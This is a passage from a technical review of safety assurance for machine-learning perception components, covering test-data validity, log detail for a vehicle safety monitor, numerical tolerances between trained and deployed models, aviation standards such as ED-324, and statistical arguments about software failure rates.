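Jöckel and colleagues start from three properties test data needs. The developers must not have used it while building the model, it must represent the situations in which the product will work, and its labels must be correct. Each property becomes a claim, supported by a measure such as "find and correct wrong labels". Each measure has a blueprint, which is a notebook with step-by-step code. When a data scientist runs it on a project's data, the notebook stores the results, the versions of the data and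 model, and a written conclusion about how far the results support the claim. An assessor can read the notebook and run it again.

The example uses pictures of traffic signs. The code lists labels that differ from a model's confident predictions, and people check those pictures. This works for scattered mistakes, such as an annotator choosing the wrong speed limit. It would probably miss the error if a script shifted every pedestrian's bounding box, because the model would have learned the shift and its predictions would match the labels.

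pyAC would make it much easier to fill the empty place beneath "The software that prepared the data, trained the model and scored the test is adequate". But Jöckel and colleagues present a demonstration and don't measure whether notebooks lead to better arguments. The notebook's own code is also a tool that can hide an error, so by the reasoning of ISO 26262 someone has to check that code as well.

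### What a test log has to record

Test software can work correctly and still discard information that the safety argument needs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow a self-driving car's plan or intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should, and some logs record only that a failure occurred, not which kind.

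Until a failure occurs, a cautious assessor's calculated confidence that the monitor fails rarely enough is the same with the coarse log as with the detailed one. After one failure, an assessor with the coarse log can regain the required 95% confidence if enough further decisions pass without another. With the detailed log and the same weak assumptions, confidence drops to zero and never recovers.

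A more detailed log can reduce confidence if a sceptic believes that a good monitor would never intervene needlessly and that its rare failures would all be missed interventions. One needless intervention would then prove to the sceptic that the monitor isn't good. The coarse log doesn't show which type of failure occurred, so a calculation meant to be cautious comes out too optimistic. If the assessor can justify assuming that every monitor has at least a tiny probability of each type of failure, confidence recovers with the detailed log too.

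The zero comes from an extreme form of doubt that few real assessors would hold. But the case for recording the type of each emergency-brake failure doesn't depend on that calculation, because a log that records only "4 errors in 50,000 decisions" can't support separate claims about missed pedestrians and ghost braking. Salako and Muhammad also describe logs that record the software version, the driving conditions and enough of the input for someone to judge each decision later.

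That judgement may require another tool, a simulator, because nobody sees what would have happened if the car hadn't braked. A fault in the simulator could cause a needless stop to be recorded as justified, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations don't allow for such mistakes.

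## How closely must the deployed model reproduce the model that was tested?

The safety case for the emergency brake relies on a log showing that the trained and deployed models give matching results on the same images. To define a match, someone has to set a limit on how much the results may differ. Nobody will object if the two models place the left edge of a bounding box 0.0003 pixels apart, but a difference of seven pixels could matter. Engineers can calculate the limit if they know how accurate the detector has to be.

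### Why the two models differ

A training framework and an inference runtime can both do the mathematics correctly and still produce different numbers. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations, as it does in training. Processors also differ in how often they round. Many have a fused instruction that multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds only once. With rounding to three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 if the processor rounds the product to 1.02 before subtracting, but 0.0001 with the fused instruction.

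The compiler chooses whether to use this instruction. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) add that a compiler can change a result just by moving an intermediate value from a register to memory, because some registers hold more digits. Mathematical libraries also approximate functions such as the exponential in different ways.

Reduced precision causes larger differences. Developers often convert a network to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. An 8-bit integer can only hold values from −128 to 127, so for 127 + 1, one chip may return 127 and another −128.

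Sometimes two frameworks use the same name for different operations. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, give the example of max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. If the windows don't fit evenly, the framework pads the edges. Keras can pad the right and bottom edges only, whereas PyTorch pads opposite edges equally. For a row with the values 9, 1, 2, 8, 3 and windows of two, Keras compares 9 with 1 and 2 with 8, then takes the 3 by itself, giving 9, 8, 3. PyTorch takes the 9 by itself, then compares 1 with 2 and 8 with 3, giving 9, 2, 8. Both results have three values, so checking the dimensions would not reveal the difference. A converter has to add a separate padding step to convert one version into the other correctly.

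Valot and colleagues found that ONNX, an exchange format that should settle these questions, sometimes omits critical details from its definitions of operations. ONNX also doesn't define what happens when a result is too large for its number format. A working group called SONNX has begun to write a safety-related profile of ONNX with more precise definitions.

Jajal and colleagues found that converters add faults, mostly in the step that replaces each operation with its ONNX equivalent. Valot and colleagues always had to adjust the exported ONNX file before their code generators would accept it. One of their models needed a type of layer that none of the generators supported, so they rebuilt that model by hand in another tool. They consider it unclear whether a converted model is equivalent to the original unless the converter is qualified, the converter has a long record of use, or somebody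 reviews both versions.

### Aviation's answer

Aviation's standards bodies are writing a standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It builds on the W-shaped process described in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). In the first half of the W, developers prepare the data, then train and test the model. In the second half, they implement it on the aircraft's computer and verify the result. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the model moves from the development environment to the aircraft's computer.

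A written description of the model connects the two halves of the work. It contains every operation, every connection between operations and every weight, but leaves out anything used only in training, such as the learning rate. The description has to be unambiguous because the programmers use it as their specification. They develop the code as ordinary software under DO-178C, with the usual reviews, tests and requirements tracing. Dmitriev and colleagues had divided the work in much the same way for their Level D study.

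The deployed model must keep the properties that engineers verified on the trained model, a requirement called semantics preservation. Gauffriau and colleagues want to check this at each step as the model goes from framework to description to source code to executable program. People must be able to trace the code back to the description. The program must also fix its memory use and order of operations in advance, so that engineers can calculate its longest possible running time. Mainstream deployment software, however, usually assigns work to processors while it runs, and it may make small changes to the model.

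Gauffriau and colleagues preferred NNEF, another exchange format, to ONNX. NNEF describes the network in readable text with every setting explicit, including the amount of padding on each edge. It doesn't formally define when each instruction may run, so they added rules for this.

EASA takes a similar approach in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Developers must identify every conversion and optimisation after training and confirm that it does not harm the model's behaviour. They must also set tolerances for comparing the outputs of the trained and deployed models, assess differences in mathematical libraries and hardware, and run the deployed model on the test data. If they verify all the model's properties on the aircraft's own platform, they need not assess those differences.

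EASA gives no figure for the tolerances. It also says that existing guidance for aircraft hardware doesn't account for the peculiarities of graphics processors, and that these processors need their own guidance. This matters because large image detectors usually run on them. The 2024 paper requires developers to verify that the test procedures for the trained model are correct. Dmitriev and colleagues had not found this objective in the 2023 version.

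### Limits and status of the aviation rules

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee writing the standard, describes a first issue limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Training must be finished before the model goes into service. The standard covers software up to Level C, whose failure would have at most a "major" effect on the aircraft, which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Developers can't use the standard if a hazard analysis calls for a higher level. A later issue is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

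The committee has worked since 2019, and its first American ballot brought in about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

EASA's own rules are also unfinished. In response to the European Union's AI Act, it has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a new draft concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. Engineers can use these documents as a guide for now, but none of them gives a number for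 how closely the deployed model must match the tested one.

### Calculating the permitted difference

Gauffriau and colleagues understood the draft standard to require exact reproduction. Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, consider this too costly in most cases. To copy a training framework exactly, engineers would have to work out everything it does internally, and the result would apply only to one version of the framework. They propose a method that allows a difference and calculates how large it may be:

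1. The designers choose a metric M, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer, and a bound R that M must not exceed.
2. They test the trained model and check that M is at most R − g. The budget g is the part of the permitted error that they leave for the implementation.
3. The engineers work out ε, the largest difference between the two models' outputs that cannot use up more than g.
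4. They run both models on the same inputs and check that no pair of outputs differs by more than ε.

Suppose the network in the car also estimates the distance to a pedestrian, and the estimate may be wrong by at most 2.0 metres. In the test, the trained model's worst error is 1.7 metres. Let f be the correct distance for an image, f₁ the trained model's estimate and f₂ the deployed model's estimate. Then

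f₂ − f = (f₂ − f₁) + (f₁ − f),

and since a sum can't be larger than the sizes of its parts added together,

|f₂ − f| ≤ |f₂ − f₁| + |f₁ − f| ≤ ε + 1.7.

The right-hand side stays within 2.0 metres if ε is at most 0.3 metres. Here g equals ε, because a difference of 0.3 metres can add at most 0.3 metres to the worst error.

This limit is safe but can be stricter than necessary. If the trained model is wrong by only 0.2 metres on some image, the deployed model could differ from it by a metre there and still be well within the bound. When the difference exceeds ε, the deployed model may still be adequate, but the engineers can no longer rely on this argument and must check the model's output against the correct answer.

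When a design has several metrics, the smallest ε applies to all of them. If the trained model meets its bound with no margin, ε is zero, and the deployed model must give exactly the same outputs.

### The limit for a pedestrian detector

A miss rate needs a different calculation, because a tiny change in a score either removes a detection or has no effect. Suppose the trained model misses 64 of 1,000 pedestrians in the test. SMIRK's limit of 7% allows 70 misses, so the deployed model can miss six more. The engineers sort the 936 detected pedestrians by confidence score. If the seventh-lowest score is 0.004 above the detection threshold, the deployed model will lose at most six of these detections as long as each of its scores differs from the trained model's by less than 0.004.

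Valot and colleagues do this for classifiers by trying many values of ε and calculating the worst possible accuracy for each. For detectors, they consider the position of the boxes. Suppose a pedestrian's correct box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the trained model draws a 30 by 80 pixel box in the middle of it. The overlap score is 0.6, which counts as a hit if the threshold is 0.5. If the deployed model moves every edge inwards by one pixel, the score falls to 0.55. If it moves them by two pixels, the score falls to 0.49 and the detection becomes a miss.

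The formulas for boxes don't cover a confidence score that drops below its threshold, so a pedestrian detector needs separate limits for scores and coordinates. Valot and colleagues tried their method on two models that each estimate a single quantity, and neither is a detector.

### Two formulas that need correcting

Developers often judge a model by averages as well as by its worst error. The bias is the average error with its sign, so overestimates and underestimates cancel each other out. Moving from the trained to the deployed model changes the bias by the average of f₂ − f₁, which can't be larger than ε. Therefore

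|bias of the deployed model| ≤ |bias of the trained model| + ε,

and the permitted difference is ε = R − |bias of the trained model|. Valot and colleagues derive the same inequality but print a formula for ε that subtracts the trained model's maximum error instead of its bias. This must be a slip. For one of their models, the bound on the bias is 0.03 and the maximum error is 0.55, so the printed formula would give a negative limit. Their table of results gives 0.012, which agrees with the correct formula, since the model's bias is −0.017 and they presumably calculated with more digits.

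A mistake in another formula does affect their results. Valot and colleagues calculate that a difference of ε between the tested and deployed models' outputs can increase the mean squared error (the average of the squared errors) by at most ε² + 2ε × |bias|. But suppose the tested model makes two errors, +1 and −1, so its bias is 0 and its mean squared error is 1. If the deployed model's outputs differ by 0.1 and its errors are +1.1 and −1.1, its mean squared error is 1.21, which is more than the formula's maximum of 1.01.

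The bias is the wrong quantity here because positive and negative errors cancel in it, while the deployed model can make both kinds worse. The formula should use the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of sign:

g = ε² + 2ε × mean absolute error.

In the example, this gives 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21, which is exactly the increase. The same mistake affects the margin for R², a score that compares the squared errors with the spread of the correct values. R² sets the tightest limit for both of the paper's models. Valot and colleagues calculated limits of 0.008 and 0.015, but the corrected formula gives about 0.003 for both.

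### Results from two helicopter models

One of the two models estimates a helicopter's weight in flight from 20 measurements over 16 time steps, and the other estimates the loads on the aircraft. Valot and colleagues trained both in Keras and exported them to ONNX. They then ran the models on an Intel server in several number formats, and as C code on a PowerPC processor designed for embedded systems. They compared the outputs on 4,288 test inputs for the weight model and 2,000 for the load model. The table gives the largest difference from the trained model's output.

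| Number format | Computer | Weight model | Load model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | Server | 0.0000006 | – |
| 32-bit floating point | Server | 0.0000007 | 0.0000003 |
| 32-bit floating point | Embedded | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point | Server | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| bfloat16 | Server | 0.02 (fail) | 0.01 (fail) |
| 16-bit integer | Server | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integer | Server | 0.002 | 0.01 (fail) |
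| 12-bit integer | Server | 0.02 (fail) | 0.03 (fail) |
| 10-bit integer | Server | 0.03 (fail) | 0.1 (fail) |

The failures are the ones the paper reports. With the corrected limit of about 0.003, only the verdict on the weight model in 16-bit floating point is in doubt, because its rounded difference is too close to the limit to call. The corrected limit would also explain why two versions of the load model with a difference of 0.01 fail in the paper, since 0.01 is below the paper's own limit of 0.015 but clearly above 0.003.

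The bfloat16 format does worse than ordinary 16-bit floating point because it uses more of its bits to represent very large and very small numbers, leaving 8 bits of precision instead of 11.

On the embedded processor, the 32-bit versions differ from the trained models by less than 1/4000 of the corrected limit, so ordinary rounding does not justify requiring an exact copy of these two models. But both are small networks, and the engineers switched off the compiler's optimisations. A large detector on a graphics processor would probably show larger differences, because it performs far more operations, in an order that can change from run to run.

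Engineers should keep looking for bugs even when a difference is below ε. If the 32-bit load model differed by 0.001 on some input, it would pass, but the difference would be over a thousand times larger than rounding normally causes. It might come from a bug that has a small effect on that input and a large one on another. A second, much tighter limit based on the rounding engineers expect would help them find such bugs.

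### How much detail the description needs

How small the differences turn out to be depends partly on how much the model's description specifies. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| Level | What the description specifies | What it still leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical operations, on ideal numbers | Number formats |
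| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result doesn't fit | The order of additions and multiplications |
| SL2 | The order of every operation, and the approximation for each function | Registers, fused instructions and rounding rules |
| SL3 | How the hardware carries out each operation | Nothing that affects the output |

At SL3, the two models give the same result down to the last bit. ONNX roughly reaches SL0. It falls short of SL1 because it specifies the number formats but not what happens when a result is out of range. The padding in the max-pooling example belongs to SL0 because the frameworks differ in the mathematics, which extra precision would not fix.

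A more detailed description takes more work, but it reduces the differences between the deployed model and the trained one, which leaves more of the error budget for the trained model. If the distance estimate may be wrong by up to 2.0 metres and the engineers can guarantee a difference of at most 0.01 metres, they can accept a trained model with a worst error of 1.99 metres. If cruder arithmetic allows a difference of 0.3 metres, the trained model's worst error can be at most 1.7 metres. Generating plain C code from a description doesn't by itself ensure an exact copy. In the helicopter tests, the C versions came very close to the trained models but were not identical.

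### What a match can and cannot prove

This method starts from a safety requirement of the product and derives the numerical limit that an ASIL doesn't supply. A test can then refute the claim that the runtime meets that limit. The required quality depends on both the hazard and the model, so the same runtime may be good enough for one network but not for another.

However, the comparison can look redundant if the engineers have labelled test images, because they can run the deployed model on them and count its misses directly, as EASA requires anyway. For the emergency brake, a test with 5,000 images takes a little over eight minutes at ten images a second. The direct test also doesn't rely on a formula for ε, which could be wrong.

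Comparing the deployed model's outputs with the trained model's is useful where the deployed model can't be tested directly. The comparison requires no correct answers, so engineers can run it on millions of unlabelled images from the road. Valot and colleagues point out that it doesn't require knowledge of the metrics either, so a separate team can carry it out. Engineers can also use it to extend a mathematical proof from the trained model to the deployed one. Suppose they have proved that a slight change in brightness never moves the trained model's distance estimate by more than 0.5 metres. If the two models never differ by more than 0.1 metres, the same change can move the deployed model's estimate by at most 0.7 metres, because its estimates before and after the change may each differ from the trained model's by 0.1 metres.

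That proof requires the limit to hold for every possible image, and measurements on a test set can't show this. Developers who convert a network to 8-bit integers usually use sample images to choose the range of values the integers will represent. A picture with low sun on a wet road may produce values outside that range, which the runtime cuts off at the range's limits. The original and converted models could agree closely on 5,000 test images and differ by several metres on that one.

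Valot and colleagues acknowledge the problem, saying they used the test inputs for simplicity and suggesting that later research could prove a bound on the difference or limit the probability that it exceeds ε. If 100,000 independently chosen road images show no difference above ε, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 such images would exceed it. A detector that runs continuously at ten images a second could still encounter about one of these images an hour.

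A deployed model that perfectly copies the tested model also has its faults. It misses the same pedestrians, whether the cause lies in the training code or in the labels.

The result also depends on where the comparison starts. If engineers feed both models the same prepared array of pixels, they won't notice if the car's software resizes camera images differently from the developers' software. SAE International and EUROCAE count the data processing that a model needs as part of the machine-learning component. Engineers should therefore start with the raw camera image and run it through both the developers' software and the car's software. Even then, a log of outputs doesn't show whether the car produced them in time, so the runtime still needs a separate limit on its response time.

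## Can the required quality be expressed as a failure rate?

A single failure rate could cover wrong, late and missing answers, and engineers could compare it with the model's own error rate.

Comparing failure rates alone can make the software seem unimportant. Suppose the pedestrian detector fails in 1 of 1,000 encounters, where an encounter is one approach to one pedestrian, and the software beneath it fails independently in 1 of 100,000. The car then misses about 1.01 pedestrians per 1,000 encounters instead of 1, so the software adds 1% to the risk. An engineer might conclude from this that money is better spent on training data. These rates are illustrative, as are all the rates for the emergency brake below.

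### How a rare software fault can double the risk

A detector processes more than one image of a pedestrian. Suppose it misses the pedestrian in 10% of images, and the car brakes if it detects the pedestrian in at least one of five consecutive images. If the misses are independent, the detector misses the pedestrian in all five with probability 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁵.

Suppose the software also fails in 1 of 100,000 encounters. If each failure spoils only one of the five images, the detector will nearly always find the pedestrian in at least one of the other four, and the risk rises by about 0.01%. If each failure spoils all five, as swapped colour channels would, the car fails to detect the pedestrian however good the detector is. The total risk is then 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵, twice the risk from the detector alone.

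To keep the software's share to a tenth of the total, its failure probability s has to satisfy

s / (10⁻⁵ + s) ≤ 0.1,

which gives s ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one failure in a million encounters.

This result relies on the five misses being independent, but real misses cluster. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is so well hidden that the detector misses them in every image, the model's failure probability is back to 10⁻³, and the software again adds only 1%. The first argument can therefore be correct. Engineers can't tell which case applies from the error rate on single images, because it could be 10% in both.

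A fixed share of the total is also a questionable target, because a worse model would then justify worse software. It makes more sense to start from the risk allowed for the whole car and give the software a fixed part of it.

### How many tests a number requires

If software fails with probability p in each encounter, the probability that it passes n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻⁶, this falls to 5% when n is about 3 million. So if the software passes 3 million encounters without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one in a million. In general, they need about 3/p encounters without a failure, or 3/r hours for continuously running software with an allowed failure rate of r per hour. If one failure occurs, they need 4.7 million encounters in total instead of 3 million.

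| Model's failures per encounter | Software's limit for about a tenth of the total | Encounters without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

An annex to IEC 61508 contains similar figures for pre-existing software. Its table, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), calls for 3 billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence for a continuously operating SIL 4 function. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take more than eight years to accumulate that many hours.

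Three million encounters is about 600 times the number of pedestrian scenarios that SMIRK's developers simulated. But engineers can test the software alone without staging each encounter, by replaying recorded images on the car's computer and comparing its output with that of a reference implementation. At ten images a second, a five-image sequence takes half a second, so one computer could process 3 million sequences in about 17 days. Finding 3 million recordings that are independent and typical of the road would be much harder. A replay also bypasses the camera and its driver software.

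Some engineers hope to reduce the testing by running two different inference runtimes and braking if either detects a pedestrian. If each failed independently in 1 of 1,000 encounters, both would fail in 1 of 1,000,000. Daniels and Tudor describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Hatton later used the same data to estimate that a majority vote among three versions was 5 to 9 times as reliable as a single version, which is a useful gain but far less than the factor of 1,000 that independence would give the two runtimes.

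### Why debugging doesn't get there

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined whether developers could reach very low failure rates by testing a program and repairing each fault they found. They used failure data from a command and control system to estimate its expected time to the next failure as debugging went on. After 40 failures, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and its expected time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units, and the expected time had risen to 1,054. Testing time had grown almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold.

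Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A better statistical model wouldn't make up for the lack of information in the failure record.

They conclude that nobody had a way to demonstrate the most extreme targets for complex software, such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour in an airliner. Daniels and Tudor also cite a paper by Butler and Finelli from the same year on the very large number of hours such a demonstration would take. The emergency brake's target of 10⁻⁶ per encounter is more modest, and a large replay test could demonstrate it, at least for faults that such a test can trigger.

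### Is a software failure rate meaningful?

Daniels and Tudor report Ladkin and Littlewood's argument that software can have a failure probability even though its faults are systematic, because nobody knows when the program will next receive an input that makes it fail. The probability describes how often such inputs arrive. For example, a detector that always misses people in yellow raincoats will fail more often in a wet city than in a dry one, although its code and weights are identical in both.

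Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers who express every other risk in a system as a number have no good reason to exempt the software. Even very low required rates aren't absurd, because by their calculation 10⁻⁹ failures per hour still means about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Daniels and Tudor reject most of this. They consider software's reliability to be either 1 or 0, and object that the usual calculations assume each run is independent and equally likely to fail. Suppose a program counts its runs in a 16-bit number, which wraps around to zero after 65,535 and causes a wrong result. The program will work 65,535 times in a row and then fail. If the emergency brake counted its images this way, it would fail after 1 hour and 49 minutes of driving. A test that restarted the program after each short recording would never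 reach the failure.

Another of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The 3/r rule would then give 95% confidence in a rate below one failure in about 11,700 hours, even though the program was certain to fail the next day.

In both examples, the tests left out a condition that later occurred. Littlewood and Strigini's method already required representative tests, so the examples don't show that the probability is meaningless. But Daniels and Tudor make a strong practical point, which is that engineers have to know everything the program depends on before they can call a test representative, and they often don't. DO-178C likewise reports finding no trustworthy method for predicting software reliability.

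For the emergency brake, a failure rate suits some parts of the software better than others. The network's arithmetic should depend only on the image and the weights, so engineers can sample images and count wrong results. Memory management, scheduling and compilers that reuse earlier work depend on what the computer did before. A failure rate from short replays is therefore reasonable evidence about the arithmetic but very weak evidence about these other parts. For those, engineers need long runs on the complete computer and a careful review of the code.

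### The probability that the software has no faults

Engineers who follow a strict development process try to write a program that never fails, rather than one that fails once in a million runs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore suggested asking how likely the software is to be perfect. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) adopts this view and treats the work that DO-178C requires as evidence of possible perfection. It also follows Strigini and Povyakalo, who base their initial confidence on evidence such as formal proofs and good development practice, and then add the results of failure-free operation.

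This connects the two sides of the dispute, because the quality of the development process now enters the calculation as a probability. Suppose engineers are 90% confident before testing that the runtime has no fault that matters in the car. To be cautious, they assume that if it does have one, it fails just over once in a million encounters, since a more frequent fault would be easier to find. After n encounters without a failure, the probability that the runtime is faulty is

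0.1 × L / (0.9 + 0.1 × L), where L = (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

This drops to 5% after about 750,000 encounters, a quarter of the 3 million they would otherwise need. The saving depends heavily on the initial confidence:

| Initial confidence that the software is fault-free | Failure-free encounters for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 95% | None |

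The last row looks too good because it relies on a 95% probability that the software is fault-free, which is hard to justify. No standard links an integrity level to such a probability, and Zhao and colleagues call establishing this confidence rigorously an open challenge. An engineer could raise the estimate from 80% to 95%, and so need 1.6 million fewer tests, without learning anything new about the runtime.

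The calculation belongs to a family of methods called conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues trace to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires an expert to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. The conservative version needs only one or two such judgements and fills in the rest as pessimistically as possible.

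Nobody could honestly claim 90% for a complete installation of PyTorch, given how many silent faults researchers found in its compiler in 2026 alone. But the claim needs to cover only the few dozen operations that the detector uses, under the conditions in the car. Engineers also have to define a fault, since every runtime rounds its results. They could count any output that arrives late or differs from the tested model's by more than ε.

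An average failure probability can also hide how the risk is spread. Suppose one runtime has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would affect 1 in 10,000 encounters, while another is certain to have a fault that affects one in a million. Both average one failure per million encounters. In a fleet with a million encounters a year, the second runtime would fail about once a year. The first would most likely never fail, but there is a 1% chance that it would fail about 100 times a year until somebody repaired it. A carmaker might prefer the first runtime if it could quickly detect and repair such a fault, and the second otherwise.

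### What an update does to the evidence

All these calculations apply to one version of the software. Daniels and Tudor argue that any change restarts the count, unless engineers can explain why the earlier results still hold. They point out that 10,000 hours without a failure are much better evidence than 10,000 hours with ten failures and ten repairs, although no known fault remains in either case. They would expect more faults to appear after the ten repairs.

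A repair can also make things worse. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that engineers can become confident in a repair only by running the software for a long time afterwards. The compiler bug at Anthropic, for example, took effect only after a repair, so years of good results with the old version would not have been evidence about the new one.

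If 100,000 cars each have one relevant encounter a month, they need 30 months to collect 3 million encounters. A carmaker that updates its software every three months would never collect that many on the road for any one version. The 17-day replay is more practical because engineers can repeat it for every release.

Retraining can invalidate evidence about the runtime too, even if its code stays the same, because the new network performs the same operations on different numbers and some faults appear only with extreme values. Engineers would have a better case for keeping the old test results if they could show that the new values stay within the range the earlier tests covered.

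Some of the old evidence may still count after a larger change. Zhao and colleagues cite a method by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues for software that its developers believe is better than the version it replaces. The assessor treats the failure probabilities of the two versions as related, so a good record for the old one raises confidence in the new one. The size of this increase depends on how sure the assessor is that the update introduced no new fault.

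### Formulas for machine-learning components

Researchers have published several calculations that connect a learned model's errors with a safety target. None of the five examined here has a separate term for failures of the supporting software.

Zhao and colleagues define the failure probability as a sum over all possible inputs x:

failure probability = Σ (1 if the network's answer for x is wrong, otherwise 0) × (probability of x).

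This formula represents the network as a mathematical function and leaves out the program that computes it. Zhao and colleagues do allow for doubt about one piece of software, the tool that proves properties of the network, by lowering their confidence in its results.

Engineers could replace the network's answer in the formula with the deployed program's. The sum would then include errors in decoding, scaling and arithmetic. It still couldn't include a late answer or an error left over from an earlier image, because neither depends on x alone.

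Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the same kind of sum but divide the inputs into small cells. They estimate how often the model errs in each cell and weight the result by how often inputs fall in that cell. In a simple example with points on a square, this method estimated an error rate of 0.49%, while the ordinary test gave 1.8%. The difference between the two results is more than a thousand times as large as a software failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

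Their formula has no term for software, and a footnote leaves code quality to conventional methods. But they analyze the whole system, an underwater vehicle, with a fault tree, a diagram that traces how failures of individual parts combine into an accident. Those parts can include ordinary software.

The calculation closest to the five-image example concerns an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently, the probability of missing it in 7 or more is

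Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches the limit at p = 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. At that value the sum is only 5 × 10⁻⁵, so three quarters of the permitted risk is left over. Some of it could go to the software, but Pai doesn't allocate it. He follows aviation practice in leaving errors in conventional software out of the fault tree. He also assumes that the image data arrive uncorrupted and in the right order.

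Pai acknowledges that the 12 images are not independent, so the leftover risk could disappear anyway. A network that never recognises one sign in ten, but finds the others in every image, also has a miss rate of 0.1 per image, yet it would miss signs 500 times as often as the limit allows. Pai therefore uses the formula only to set requirements and wants engineers to test the component on realistic image sequences. His definition of the component includes the software before and after the network, so a test of the complete component would also count failures in that software.

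Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, go furthest in adding terms to the model's error rate. They argue that a failure probability makes sense even for systematic faults, because some faults will remain and engineers can estimate how often these will take effect. Their example is a car that must recognise stop signs and may miss at most 0.2% of them without a warning, at a confidence of 99.99%. On 100,000 test images, the network may then miss fewer than 149. The limit on its error rate changes as they take more into account:

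| What the calculation includes | Highest permitted error rate of the model |
|---|---|
| Test errors only | 0.20% |
| Use outside the intended conditions, 0.05% of the time | 0.15% |
| A monitor that catches 30% of the dangerous errors | 0.21% |
| A GPS check that catches about half of the use outside the intended conditions | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels on 0.1% of the test images | 0.15% |

Each row includes the rows above it. A term for software failures could easily be added. If engineers reserved a tenth of the target, 0.02%, for software failures that nothing catches, the limit in the last row would fall from 0.15% to about 0.12%. To support the 0.02% at the same confidence, they would need about 46,000 independent stop signs without a software failure. That many is feasible because the target is much less strict than 10⁻⁶.

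Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, calculate a failure probability that covers some of the software without a separate term for it. Their network detects runways and may fail in at most 1 of 10,000 landing approaches. They convert it from PyTorch to the format that runs on the aircraft and calculate the failure probability for the converted version, so the result includes errors from the conversion. An early estimate, from a search they stopped after 33 steps to illustrate the method, was 58 times the limit. They suggest that a developer in this position could restrict the detector to use within two nautical miles of the runway. For the inference software, they rely on development under DO-178C and on tests of its speed and execution errors.

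| Work | What the calculation estimates | Treatment of supporting software |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Wrong answers on random inputs | No term, except doubt about the proof tool |
| Dong and colleagues | Wrong answers, cell by cell | No term; code quality left to conventional methods |
| Pai | Signs missed in a sequence of 12 images | No term; assumes uncorrupted data |
| Kläs and colleagues | Dangerous errors without a warning | No term, though there are terms for wrong labels and misuse |
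| Durand and colleagues | Runways missed on approach | Conversion errors count; the rest depends on careful development |

The missing software term matters less if engineers test the complete component, because a missed pedestrian counts against the target whatever the cause. This can also take fewer encounters. If the car may miss one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters, 300,000 encounters without a miss are enough for 95% confidence that the component meets that limit, whereas testing the software separately to a tenth of the limit takes 3 million. But the combined test needs real or realistic encounters with known correct answers, and engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain the network. It also doesn't cover conditions that never occur during it, such as a computer that has been running for two hours. For those conditions, engineers would still have to add a software term or argue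 from how the software was built.

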